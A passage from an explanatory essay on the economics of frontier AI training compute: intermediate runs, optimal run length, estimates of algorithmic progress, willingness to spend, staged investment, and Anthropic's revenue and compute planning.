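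However, these totals are weak evidence about intermediate runs, because outsiders don't know how large OpenAI's de-risking runs were. A company could use nine tenths of its research compute on small experiments, then scale up a hundredfold in one step, and its totals would look the same.

### The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-4 used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, which seems to break the rule of scaling by one order of magnitude at a time, even though GPT-4 was on the field's trend line.

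OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a test run of its rebuilt training system, and that fixing some bugs it found then helped make GPT-4's training unusually stable. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-3.5 is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3 and an eighth as much as GPT-4. By that estimate, the 67-fold jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was two steps of about eightfold each, both within Hassabis's limit. The tenfold step to GPT-4.5 was right at that limit.

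This is the best evidence that a leading developer has followed the rule, but it comes from a company describing its own success. It also shows why the rule is hard to test. Intermediate runs don't have to become products, so when a company appears to make a very large jump, outsiders can't be sure that it didn't train an undisclosed model in between.

Earlier jumps may have been larger. By Transformer's figures, GPT-2 used about 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-3 used roughly 300 times as much. But the hardware used to develop GPT-3 cost only about $4 million, so OpenAI could have afforded to fail and try again. The same risk is much more worrying when a run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

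### Learning from rivals' runs

A developer doesn't have to pay for every intermediate run itself. Google trained PaLM with about eight times the compute of GPT-3 and published details of its problems, including the loss spikes, so anyone planning a larger model could learn from them. Denain and Wu list other ways lessons spread: researchers hear rumours, sometimes it's enough to know that something is possible, and developers study how a rival's model behaves or train on its output. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this last purpose.

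Companies that are catching up should therefore be able to skip steps and spend less on experiments, but the evidence for this is thin. MiniMax puts a larger share of its research compute into final runs than OpenAI does, as expected of a follower, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

OPT shows that lessons borrowed from another lab can be of limited use. Zhang and colleagues copied most of GPT-3's published settings to avoid instability, but their run was still unstable. Models of GPT-3's size already existed, but the largest dense (non-sparse) model Meta had previously released had 13 billion parameters. Many of the run's problems came from Meta's own machines and software, which OpenAI's paper couldn't have helped with. Companies have also published much less since GPT-4, so rivals now have fewer details to copy.

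Shared lessons might help explain why growth is smooth across the whole field. If companies learn from each other's runs, they will tend to reach each new size at about the same time, and none will be able to go far beyond what has already been tried. A follower can make a big leap without disturbing the trend, because others have already trained models that large. The leader has nobody to copy, so the argument for caution applies most strongly to the company that sets the record. Since GPT-3, no record-setting model has used more than about eight times the compute of the previous record holder. That fits this explanation, but it could also be because companies lacked the money or chips for anything bigger.

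### Why a limit on each step doesn't set a yearly rate

Hassabis gave a limit for the size of each step but didn't say how often a developer can take one, so his advice is consistent with very different growth rates. If a developer takes a tenfold step every year, its training compute grows 10x a year. A tenfold step every 19 months gives 4.2x a year, which is how fast the frontier has grown since 2018, and one every three years gives only about 2.2x.

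xAI is the clearest example of the difference, since its two steps of at least tenfold in under 16 months amount to more than 30x a year. Each step was only at or somewhat above Hassabis's limit. xAI started from a small model and could learn from companies ahead of it, so a leader might not be able to move as fast. But xAI's second step took it to the frontier, and Grok 3 set a new record.

The yearly growth rate depends on the size of each step and on how long it takes to prepare the step, carry it out and learn from the result. For GPT-4.5 this cycle took about two years. Tenfold steps at that pace give growth of 3.2x a year, and a cycle of a year and a half would give 4.6x. Both rates are surprisingly close to the actual growth of training compute in the field. Perhaps compute grows at this rate because developers need a year and a half to two years to learn from one generation and prepare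 the next.

Learning alone doesn't explain the length of the cycle, which also depended on when hardware became available. OpenAI's staff planned GPT-4.5 around a cluster they knew was coming, and they couldn't have begun the main run before it arrived, even if they had finished their tests sooner.

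## Why waiting makes a large run cheaper

A developer that has finished its tests and has its chips may still gain by waiting. Each year a dollar of training buys a more capable model, because chips do more arithmetic for the money and researchers find methods that need less arithmetic. When Sevilla described this to Filan, Filan called it a reverse interest rate. Lenders charge interest because people usually prefer a dollar now to a dollar next year, but a dollar spent on training compute is worth more next year.

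Sevilla guessed, as a second explanation for the smooth growth, that developers put off giant runs because waiting makes them cheaper. This argument gives a fairly firm limit on how long a run should last, but it is a much weaker guide to how much a developer should spend on one.

### The falling price of GPT-2

Sevilla's example was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Sevilla recalled that the original cost around $100,000 to train, and Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, had just trained an equivalent model for about $700. The $100,000 figure was probably too high. Karpathy's later write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), estimates the original cost at $43,000, based on 32 Google chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour per chip.

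| Date | Hardware and time | Cost | Average fall per year since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3s, 168 hours | $43,000 | |
| 2024 | 8 H100s, 24 hours | $672 | 2.3x |
| January 2026 | 8 H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 | 2.5x |
| March 2026 | 8 H100s, 2.02 hours | $48 | 2.6x |

The 2024 row comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and the last row comes from the leaderboard for *nanochat*, Karpathy's free training software. The 2026 models had to beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests.

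Karpathy attributes the fall in price to improvements in hardware, software, algorithms and data. Data can matter a lot. The March record took 27% less time than the previous one, and the only change listed on the leaderboard is a different dataset. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, cites two analyses in which the FLOP needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 1.6x to 1.7x a year. In orders of magnitude, that is a little over half of the fall in price. Most of the rest comes from cheaper, faster chips and code that uses them better.

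A frontier developer can't expect the same savings. METR studied a related contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible, in which contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. This 31-fold speedup is roughly the product of 6.7x from techniques taken directly from elsewhere, 3.0x from adapted techniques, and only 1.6x from inventions. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with methods that large developers may already have used.

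GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. Karpathy estimates that his model took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is more than ten million times that. Even among his small models, some settings didn't carry over from one size to the next.

### The best length for a run

Epoch AI uses a simple model of the same trade-off to estimate the longest training run worth doing. In the model, a developer has a fixed sum of money and a deadline. It buys chips when the run starts and uses the same chips and methods until the end. Starting later gives the run better chips and methods but less time.

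Let L be the length of the run in years, and let efficiency (the useful training a dollar's worth of chips does per year) grow at a continuous rate g. A run that starts L years before the deadline uses technology that is only exp(−gL) times as good as what will exist at the deadline. It uses that technology for L years, so:

result ∝ L × exp(−gL)

The derivative with respect to L is (1 − gL) × exp(−gL), which is zero when L = 1/g. Starting earlier increases the running time at a proportional rate of 1/L per year and reduces the efficiency at a proportional rate of g per year. The gain in running time outweighs the loss of efficiency until L reaches 1/g, after which the loss is larger.

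The continuous rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. Epoch AI estimates a factor of 1.35x a year for hardware, so g = ln(1.35) = 0.30 and the best length is 3.3 years. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that lower the compute needed for a given performance, adds another 3x a year. With both, g = 0.30 + ln(3) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

The optimum is quite flat:

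| Length of run | Result, relative to the best |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |
| 36 months | 17% |

A developer therefore loses little by running for six months or a year, but a lot by running for three years. Sevilla's extreme case was a ten-year run. At these rates, a one-year run started nine years later with the same budget would achieve about 29,000 times as much.

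Sevilla compared this with the sequencing of the human genome, where he recalled a late starter with better technology beating an older project. The two projects actually announced their drafts together, in June 2000. The public project had begun in 1990 and the company Celera in 1998, so Celera did make up eight years, but it also used data the public project had released.

Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is between 6.1 and 14.2 months, allowing for uncertainty in both growth rates. It also estimates that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that this trend will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. In 2024 Sevilla described 100 days as typical, and a run of that length growing 1.4x a year would reach 8.6 months in a little under three years, which gives roughly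 the same date. He expected runs to become two or perhaps three times as long, and thought that running one for more than a year would be technically very hard.

The model's assumptions are strict, and relaxing them can make the best run length longer or shorter. If a developer expected its budget to grow 2.4x a year and couldn't add chips during the run, it would have another reason to start late, and the best length would drop to 5.3 months. Epoch AI leaves this effect out because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips partway through, with some engineering work.

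Developers can also upgrade some software during a run, as Meta did with OPT-175B. If they could apply every software improvement this way, the limit would depend only on hardware and return to 3.3 years. But they can't easily change a model's size partway through, so Google DeepMind could hardly have turned a half-trained Gopher into Chinchilla. Behemoth's example suggests that making untested changes to the training recipe during a run is also risky.

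Renting weakens the argument for a different reason. A developer that could rent any number of chips by the hour would wait until shortly before its deadline, then use a huge number briefly. In practice, too few chips are available to do this for the largest runs.

### How fast methods improve

The 8.6-month figure depends heavily on the estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, which is much less certain than the hardware trend. The table shows the best run length under other estimates of algorithmic progress, with hardware progress kept at 1.35x a year.

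| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses of GPT-2 cited by METR | 1.6x to 1.7x | 14 to 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.23x | 11 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3x | 8.6 months |
| Epoch AI newsletter, best guess | 10x | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 16x to 60x | 2.7 to 3.9 months |

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fits a scaling law to about 230 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. The formula treats newer models as if they had more parameters and data than they do, by a factor that grows steadily with time. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 1.5x and 64x.

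Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys this and other estimates, whose error bars together range from 1.1x to 300x a year. Its author, who also worked on the threefold estimate, thinks 10x is most likely once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. He admits that he might give a different answer on another day. The older study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and he accepts that this could be a serious flaw. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting it might make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

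Researchers also disagree about what the estimates measure. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the progress they found came from the transformer and from Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training data, and both help more as runs grow. The evidence is limited, because they ran no experiments above 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³. If they are right, a developer that waits without planning a larger run will miss much of the gain.

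The highest estimates have a different problem, which is that later models' test scores may overstate their ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of ability. Developers of later models may have tuned them to the tests or trained them on text that contained the questions. In the comments, the author accepted both objections.

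A cheap later model may also depend on an expensive earlier one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and needed only 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's survey. Distillation saves money for followers, but not for a company trying to build the most capable model in the world, because it has no better model to imitate.

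Some evidence supports a middling rate. Epoch AI's survey compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a recent OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute, and estimates from their MMLU scores that efficiency improved 2x to 5x a year. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said that training costs fall about 4x a year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*. If he meant to include hardware, his figure almost exactly matches the combined effect of 3x from methods and 1.35x from chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the claims of both Epoch AI and Amodei that efficiency improves exponentially, although its author disclaims expertise. For a frontier developer deciding whether to wait, roughly 2x to 4x from methods seems more relevant than 10x or 60x, because the higher figures include gains that only followers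 can collect.

### From run length to budget

The best run length, 1/g, doesn't depend on the budget, because doubling the budget doubles the result at every length. A developer could spend a hundred times more than it did last year and still follow the formula exactly with a run of 8.6 months.

The reverse interest rate can explain budgets only if it makes large runs worth postponing, which depends on how much the delay costs. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 4.05 a year (1.35 × 3), waiting a year would have saved OpenAI about $290 million of GPT-4.5's $390 million rental cost. That saving equals about four weeks of OpenAI's 2024 revenue. OpenAI had good reason to go ahead if it expected to lose more than $290 million by going a year without the model.

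The full hundredfold increase in compute from GPT-4 would have cost $3.9 billion, and waiting a year would have saved about $2.9 billion of that, or more than nine months of revenue. The incentive to wait therefore grows with the cost of a run relative to the developer's revenue. This discourages very large jumps, but a developer whose revenue grows quickly can justify larger runs quickly, so the pace of scaling depends on revenue at least as much as on efficiency.

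Waiting is riskier for a developer with rivals. If a competitor releases a better model in the meantime, the developer may lose customers it can't easily win back. Investors might also take the delay as a sign that the company has fallen behind.

One company can wait while others improve the methods, but if all the leading companies waited, methods would probably improve more slowly and each company would have less reason to wait. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a researcher whose team at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances, reports that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Sevilla had similarly heard from people at AI companies that some labs hold back from hiring researchers because the new ones would compete for the same chips. Part of the fall in price therefore comes from runs that developers didn't postpone.

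### Whether efficiency lowers spending

Efficiency gains can be a reason to postpone spending, as in the argument for waiting, but they could just as well be a reason to spend more now. Investors faced this question in early 2025, when a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched Llama 3.1-405B with about a tenth of the compute and many commentators expected demand for chips to fall.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues the opposite. Better methods make a run of any given size produce a better model, so a very large run that wasn't worth its cost before may become worth it. Cheaper AI can also replace other things that businesses pay for, such as human labour, and then total spending on AI rises although each use costs less. Amodei likewise writes that efficiency gains typically lead companies to "spend more, not less" on training,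 because a smarter model is so valuable. (He runs a company that has to persuade investors to pay for chips.)

How efficiency gains change the best training budget depends on how a model's value rises with effective compute (compute times efficiency). Suppose every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of revenue. A new method that doubles efficiency then gives the developer one doubling at no extra cost. The next doubling would still add the same revenue and require twice the budget, so the best budget doesn't change. Efficiency gains raise the best budget if each doubling is worth more than the last, and lower it if each is worth less because customers are already satisfied.

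As computing got cheaper, spending on computers in the United States rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. After the dot-com crash, that share declined even though prices kept falling. Epoch AI suggests that consumer markets had become saturated, much as most people have no use for a second phone. It is also wary of the popular analogy with the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient engines increased total coal use, because efficiency usually reduces consumption in modern energy markets.

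Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving quickly. This shows that efficiency gains didn't stop spending from growing. It is weaker evidence that the gains caused the growth, since spending might have risen as much or more without them.

If efficiency gains do raise spending, they could help explain the steady growth in training compute. Amodei says frontier companies regularly find efficiency improvements, most worth around 1.2x, some around 2x and a few around 10x. Many small gains add up to a fairly regular trend, and each would make a slightly larger run worth paying for. But this explanation holds only while customers value each improvement more than the last, and a developer can't be sure of that until it has a model to sell.

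## How developers and investors decide what to spend

A developer has to pay for a model before anyone can buy it, so how much it risks depends on the returns its managers and investors expect. Forecasters use the term "willingness to spend" for the largest sum a developer and its investors will commit to compute at a given time.

Higher spending probably accounts for more than half of the growth in training compute, so a steady rise in willingness to spend would explain much of the steady rise in compute. But beliefs about AI can change quickly, and some people in the industry expect it to earn trillions of dollars a year. If they are right, it's odd that developers have raised their spending two- to fourfold a year rather than a hundredfold.

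### Willingness to spend in forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built the idea into her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She wanted to know when developers would be able to train an AI that transforms the economy. She estimated the compute such a model would need by comparison with living things, for instance with the computation a human brain performs, and then asked when someone could afford that much. In Epoch AI's summary of her method, three trends bring the date closer: better algorithms, cheaper computation and a growing willingness to spend. The last two determine the largest run anyone can buy:

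largest affordable run = willingness to spend × FLOP per dollar

Cotra assumed that a developer would spend about $1 billion on a training run in 2025. She assumed that spending would then double every two years until 2040 and eventually level off at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. The $1 billion figure was somewhat too high, but it was a good guess in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, when the hardware cost of developing a leading model was only a few million dollars.

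*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on the report, says Cotra's forecast of willingness to spend was pretty close. She was much further off on algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year, while later estimates gave 200%. However, Astral Codex Ten defines willingness to spend as the money companies will put into chips and data centres, and treats the length of a training run separately. Other forecasters use the term for the cost of one run, which is much smaller.

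Later forecasters kept Cotra's framework. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, for example, compares her figures with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament, including predictions about spending. Forecasts like these extrapolate willingness to spend along a curve, and they can prove accurate without explaining why investors' limits should follow one.

### An economic model that would spend $25 trillion

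Economists can also work out how much spending would be worthwhile. Epoch AI tried this in *GATE* (2025), a mathematical model of the world economy. In the model, investment goes into chips and research, more compute lets AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output funds further investment. An imaginary planner runs the whole economy and chooses the spending that maximizes people's consumption over time, counting later consumption for less.

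Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the standard settings, this planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. That is over a hundred times the model's starting figure for actual spending on compute, $200 billion a year.

The figure is so large mainly because full automation would be worth so much. Employers worldwide pay about $50 trillion a year for labour, and AI that could do all of that work would capture much of that money. If it captured half, having full automation one year earlier would be worth about $25 trillion, so spending that much to speed it up by a year would roughly break even.

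The planner doesn't have to wait for full automation to see a return, either. Once compute passes a threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed share of tasks that AI can do, which works out at roughly 15 percentage points with the standard settings. Potlogea and Ho find that the world economy might grow by more than 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. (They don't take the model's timing literally, and call its forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.)

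The model does make haste expensive, through what economists call adjustment costs. Chip factories and their suppliers can't expand quickly, so a buyer who wants many more chips this year has to pay a premium. Rearranging the formula in *GATE* gives the average price of new chips as a multiple of the ordinary price:

price multiple = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

Here x is the number of chips added per year as a fraction of existing chips, a is a timescale of two years, and χ, with a standard value of 4, sets how steeply the price rises.

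| Chips added per year, relative to existing stock | Price, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3x |
| 50% | 3.75x |
| 100% | 10x |
| 300% | 100x |

At the high end, spending 16 times as much buys only about twice as many chips. Much of a very large investment would therefore go on the premium, but the planner still finds it worth paying. In the model, more chips are always available this year at some price. A real buyer might not be able to get them this year at any price, because factories take years to build.

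The basic version also assumes the planner knows exactly how much compute it takes to automate each share of tasks. Potlogea and Ho ran another version in which the planner believes there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and also undervalues research by a factor of ten. Investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still over $16 trillion. Uncertainty causes nearly all of this drop, since undervaluing research alone barely changes investment.

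This is only weak evidence that uncertainty can't explain the gap between the model and reality, because the uncertainty in this test is mild. Even in the bad case, AI takes over nearly a third of all tasks and the planner probably does well, whereas real investors worry about losing most of their money.

Unlike any company, the planner also counts every benefit to society as its own, can't go bankrupt and has no competitors. *GATE* leaves out market structure and strategic behaviour. Potlogea and Ho offer other reasons why nobody invests $25 trillion, including fear of regulation or special taxes, the unknown cost of robots for physical work, and conformism. They can't identify the main reason, but they still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, before counting any harm AI might do.

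The model is also limited as an explanation of smooth growth because it adds compute to the largest training run continuously, while real developers start a new run every year or two. The planner's path therefore can't show whether developers should increase compute in small or large steps.

### Spending in stages

In a later 2025 essay, Epoch AI calls the $25 trillion figure dubious and gives a simpler account of how investors behave. The returns on AI are very uncertain and the sums are enormous, so investors prefer to expand in stages. They might pay for a tenfold increase in compute, see what the resulting products earn, and only then decide whether to pay for another.

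The second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion, and anyone who paid for it all at once would learn whether it was worthwhile only after spending the money. Epoch AI gives the example of Sam Altman, who met with disbelief from investors and chip makers when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

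A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the right to stop is worth. Suppose an expansion has three stages, which cost 10, 100 and 1,000. Returns have a 70% chance of holding up after each stage, and the investor receives a prize only if they hold up all three times. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%.

An investor who can stop always pays for the first stage, pays for the second with a probability of 70%, and pays for the third with a probability of 49%. The expected spending is:

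10 + 0.7 × 100 + 0.49 × 1,000 = 570

An investor who proceeds in stages needs a prize of at least 570 / 0.343, or about 1,660, to break even. An investor who goes straight to the full size spends 1,000 whatever happens, and so needs a prize of at least 1,000 / 0.343, or about 2,900. A project with a prize between those two figures is worth starting only in stages.

| Chance that returns hold at each stage | Prize needed, in stages | Prize needed, directly |
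|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,480 | 8,000 |
| 70% | 1,660 | 2,900 |
| 90% | 1,250 | 1,370 |
| 99% | 1,120 | 1,030 |

Going straight to the full size is cheaper only if the investor is more than about 95% confident at every stage. The case for intermediate training runs is similar, but the risk here is that too few customers will pay for the model, even if the run goes perfectly and the model is excellent.

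The calculation leaves out revenue from the first two stages, and including it would favour investing in stages. It also assumes that investors can learn something from an early stage about the next one. If the sales of a $1 billion model are a poor guide to the sales of a $100 billion model, the investor pays for early stages that mostly cause delay. Epoch AI objects that investors might not need to wait for sales, because they could use better benchmarks, or scaling laws that predict economic value, to judge earlier whether a larger investment will be profitable.

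Developers seem to decide how much to spend on compute more often than once per tenfold increase. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute spending at about $6 billion in mid-2024 and about $13 billion in mid-2025. At that growth rate, 2.2x a year, spending takes almost three years to grow tenfold.

Staged investment also limits a developer's compute stock (the capacity it owns or rents) more directly than it limits any single run. OpenAI's final training runs use such a small share of its research compute that it could do a much larger run without raising more money. Epoch AI expects developers to use this slack, and thinks training compute could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two after growth in the compute stock slows.

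### When it pays to hold back

*Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, sets out a general economic theory of decisions like these. An investor who can't get the money back, and who could decide later with better information, gives up the option to wait by investing today. The project therefore has to be worth more than its cost plus the value of that option. The usual textbook rule, which is to invest whenever a project is worth more than it costs, is wrong in such cases because it leaves out the option's value.

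In their simplest case, a project's value drifts up and down at random, and the investor can wait as long as it likes. It should invest once the value reaches this multiple of the cost:

value / cost = β / (β − 1)

β is the positive solution of:

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

r is the interest rate, σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year, and δ is the yearly return the investor misses by waiting. With r and δ both at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the project should be worth twice its cost. If σ is 40%, it should be worth 3.7 times its cost. Greater uncertainty makes investors hold out for more, even if they don't mind risk.

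How well this fits AI depends on whether developers can get their money back. Chip owners can recover some of their money by selling the chips or renting them out. But if demand for AI collapses, many owners will try to sell at once, and prices will be low just when they need the money. A developer that rents chips on a contract lasting several years is in much the same position.

The simplest case also assumes that information arrives while the investor waits, but a developer may learn little about the market for a better model until somebody builds one. Dixit and Pindyck's treatment of projects with several stages therefore fits this problem better, because paying for each stage gives the investor the right to continue. It supports starting with a modest investment and expanding it, rather than waiting to invest, as in the simplest case.

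### Why Anthropic didn't order a trillion dollars of compute

In a February 2026 podcast episode, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying much more compute. Amodei had a hunch that AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Patel thought anyone who believed this should want the biggest data centre possible, because the market would be worth trillions of dollars.

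Amodei replied that he was much less certain about customers than about the technology. Once such a system exists, trillions in revenue might take one year, two or conceivably five to arrive. Large companies need time to approve the purchase, check security and train their staff. But a developer has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them.

Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026. If that pace continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion a year of compute to start at that point, a $5 trillion commitment over a five-year contract. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

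The table extends his example to other growth rates.

| Growth in 2026 and 2027 | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Share of a $1 trillion yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | $1 trillion | 100% |
| 5x a year | $250 billion | 25% |
| 10x a year, but one year late | $100 billion | 10% |
| 3x a year | $90 billion | 9% |

Even if Anthropic's revenue tripled two years in a row, it would cover less than a tenth of the compute bill. Amodei therefore preferred to buy enough compute for revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away if demand grew faster.

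He had reasons to emphasize caution, since he was contrasting Anthropic with rivals, some of which he suspected hadn't done the calculations, and a reputation for prudence helps a company that sells to businesses. His caution was also relative, because he said Anthropic was buying about as much as the biggest players. But the arithmetic holds whatever his motives. If a company must pay a bill before the revenue meant to cover it arrives, it can safely let the bill grow only as fast as it is fairly sure revenue will grow.

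This explains smooth growth better than general nervousness about large sums does. A developer that plans this way takes its current revenue, applies a growth rate it feels safe with, and orders compute to match. As long as its revenue grows fairly steadily, its compute orders will too.

A developer orders its total compute before it knows how much customers will use, and training gets what is left. Amodei gave a simplified example in which a company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half for training and half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand differs from the forecast, the company still pays $100 billion for compute, but the split between training and serving customers changes. The last two rows of the table below apply his ratios to other levels of demand.

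| Demand | Revenue | Compute left for training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Half the forecast | $75 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| One and a half times the forecast | $225 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

So a disappointing year for sales would leave more chips for training, and a very good year would leave fewer for research. Errors in forecasting demand should therefore make training compute grow less smoothly than total compute, at least within a single company.

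Amodei also thinks a developer gains little by moving still more of its compute into training. Raising the share from 50% to 70% allows a run only 1.4 times as large, which is about three months of growth at the usual rate. At some point the company gains more by spending the same money on engineers or on serving customers.

### The danger of spending too little

Patel wasn't fully persuaded. When Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than buying $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

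Patel also suggested that if a company stopped training new models, it would stay profitable for only about two months. Competitors would then have better models, and the company could no longer charge a premium. This may overstate how quickly customers would leave.

In the three-stage example, competition can remove the advantage of investing in stages. Suppose the two extra stages take time, and competitors capture part of the prize during each one. If they capture about a quarter each time, the prize the investor needs rises from 1,660 to 2,900, and going in stages no longer has an advantage. When the prize is larger, smaller losses are enough. For a prize of 10,000, the direct route has the higher expected profit once competitors capture more than about 7% of the prize during each extra stage.

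People who expect AI to be extraordinarily valuable are often impatient with gradual investment. This may be because delay loses them a share of the payoff, whereas the money they could save by investing gradually and stopping early depends on the project's cost. If they expect a large enough payoff, they will accept a high risk of wasting the money.

Competition has a similar effect in Dixit and Pindyck's formula if δ includes the business an investor loses to rivals by waiting. With σ at 40%, raising δ from 4% to 20% lowers the value at which the investor should go ahead from 3.7 times the cost to about 1.5 times.

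Developers have another reason to keep spending: each model helps raise money for the next. Amodei described a model that costs $1 billion to train. The following year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But the company also spends $10 billion that year to train the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year. Investors have to cover the loss, and they are more willing to when the previous model has made money.

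Amodei used the same point to explain why no developer puts all its compute into training. A developer that did so would have no revenue, and without revenue it couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. In this respect, a company that skipped a generation to save for a giant run would be worse off than one that released a smaller model in the meantime, because it would have to ask for a much larger sum without a new model to show investors.

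Funding rounds therefore discourage a developer from falling behind, but they also make it hard to spend far more than its latest model can justify. Rivalry may also keep companies close together, since being somewhat ahead brings most of the commercial benefit and being a hundredfold ahead adds much less. This is speculative, and rivalry would instead encourage a large jump if a company believed that one such jump would win it the whole market.

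### Whether spending follows revenue

Public figures suggest that OpenAI spent more on compute than it earned in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it earned around $3.7 billion and spent nearly $7 billion on compute, almost twice its revenue. In 2025 its compute cost $16 billion. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), its annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) passed $20 billion that year, up from $6 billion in 2024. If annualised revenue grew at a steady rate during 2025, sales for the year came to about $12 billion, and compute cost about 1.4 times that amount.

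Anthropic's position in 2025 was similar. Amodei said its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion over the year. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate, sales for the year were a little under $4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in total, including $6.8 billion on compute. Investors would have had to supply the difference of about $6 billion.

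So both companies took their revenue into account but spent ahead of it. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic paid $8.95 billion for compute, a rate of nearly $18 billion a year, when its revenue at the start of the year had been about $10 billion. Spending at that rate was safe if revenue kept growing severalfold, but dangerous if it grew by only half.

Revenue then grew faster than Anthropic had planned for. Amodei said that revenue and usage grew in the first quarter at a pace of about 80x a year, while the company had planned capacity for 10x, according to *'It surprised us'* (2026) by the French technology site Clubic. Three months of growth at that pace roughly triples revenue. Annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

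Anthropic's spending has since jumped too. Josh You's estimate of nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter is more than the company spent on compute in the whole first half, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs. But revenue of $65 billion a year is about $16 billion a quarter, comfortably more than the compute bill.

This order of events suggests that revenue growth raises spending after a delay. When Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year, its compute bill grew about fourfold, and the bill jumped only after revenue had exceeded the plan. But contracts that take a year or two to fill would produce the same pattern, and compute spending also affects revenue, because a company can't sell more AI than its chips can serve.

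The surge in demand also tests Amodei's claim that research gets less compute when sales exceed the forecast. Research doesn't seem to have lost much at first, since at least 65% of the compute bill for the first half of 2026 still went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic may have had more spare capacity than he implied.

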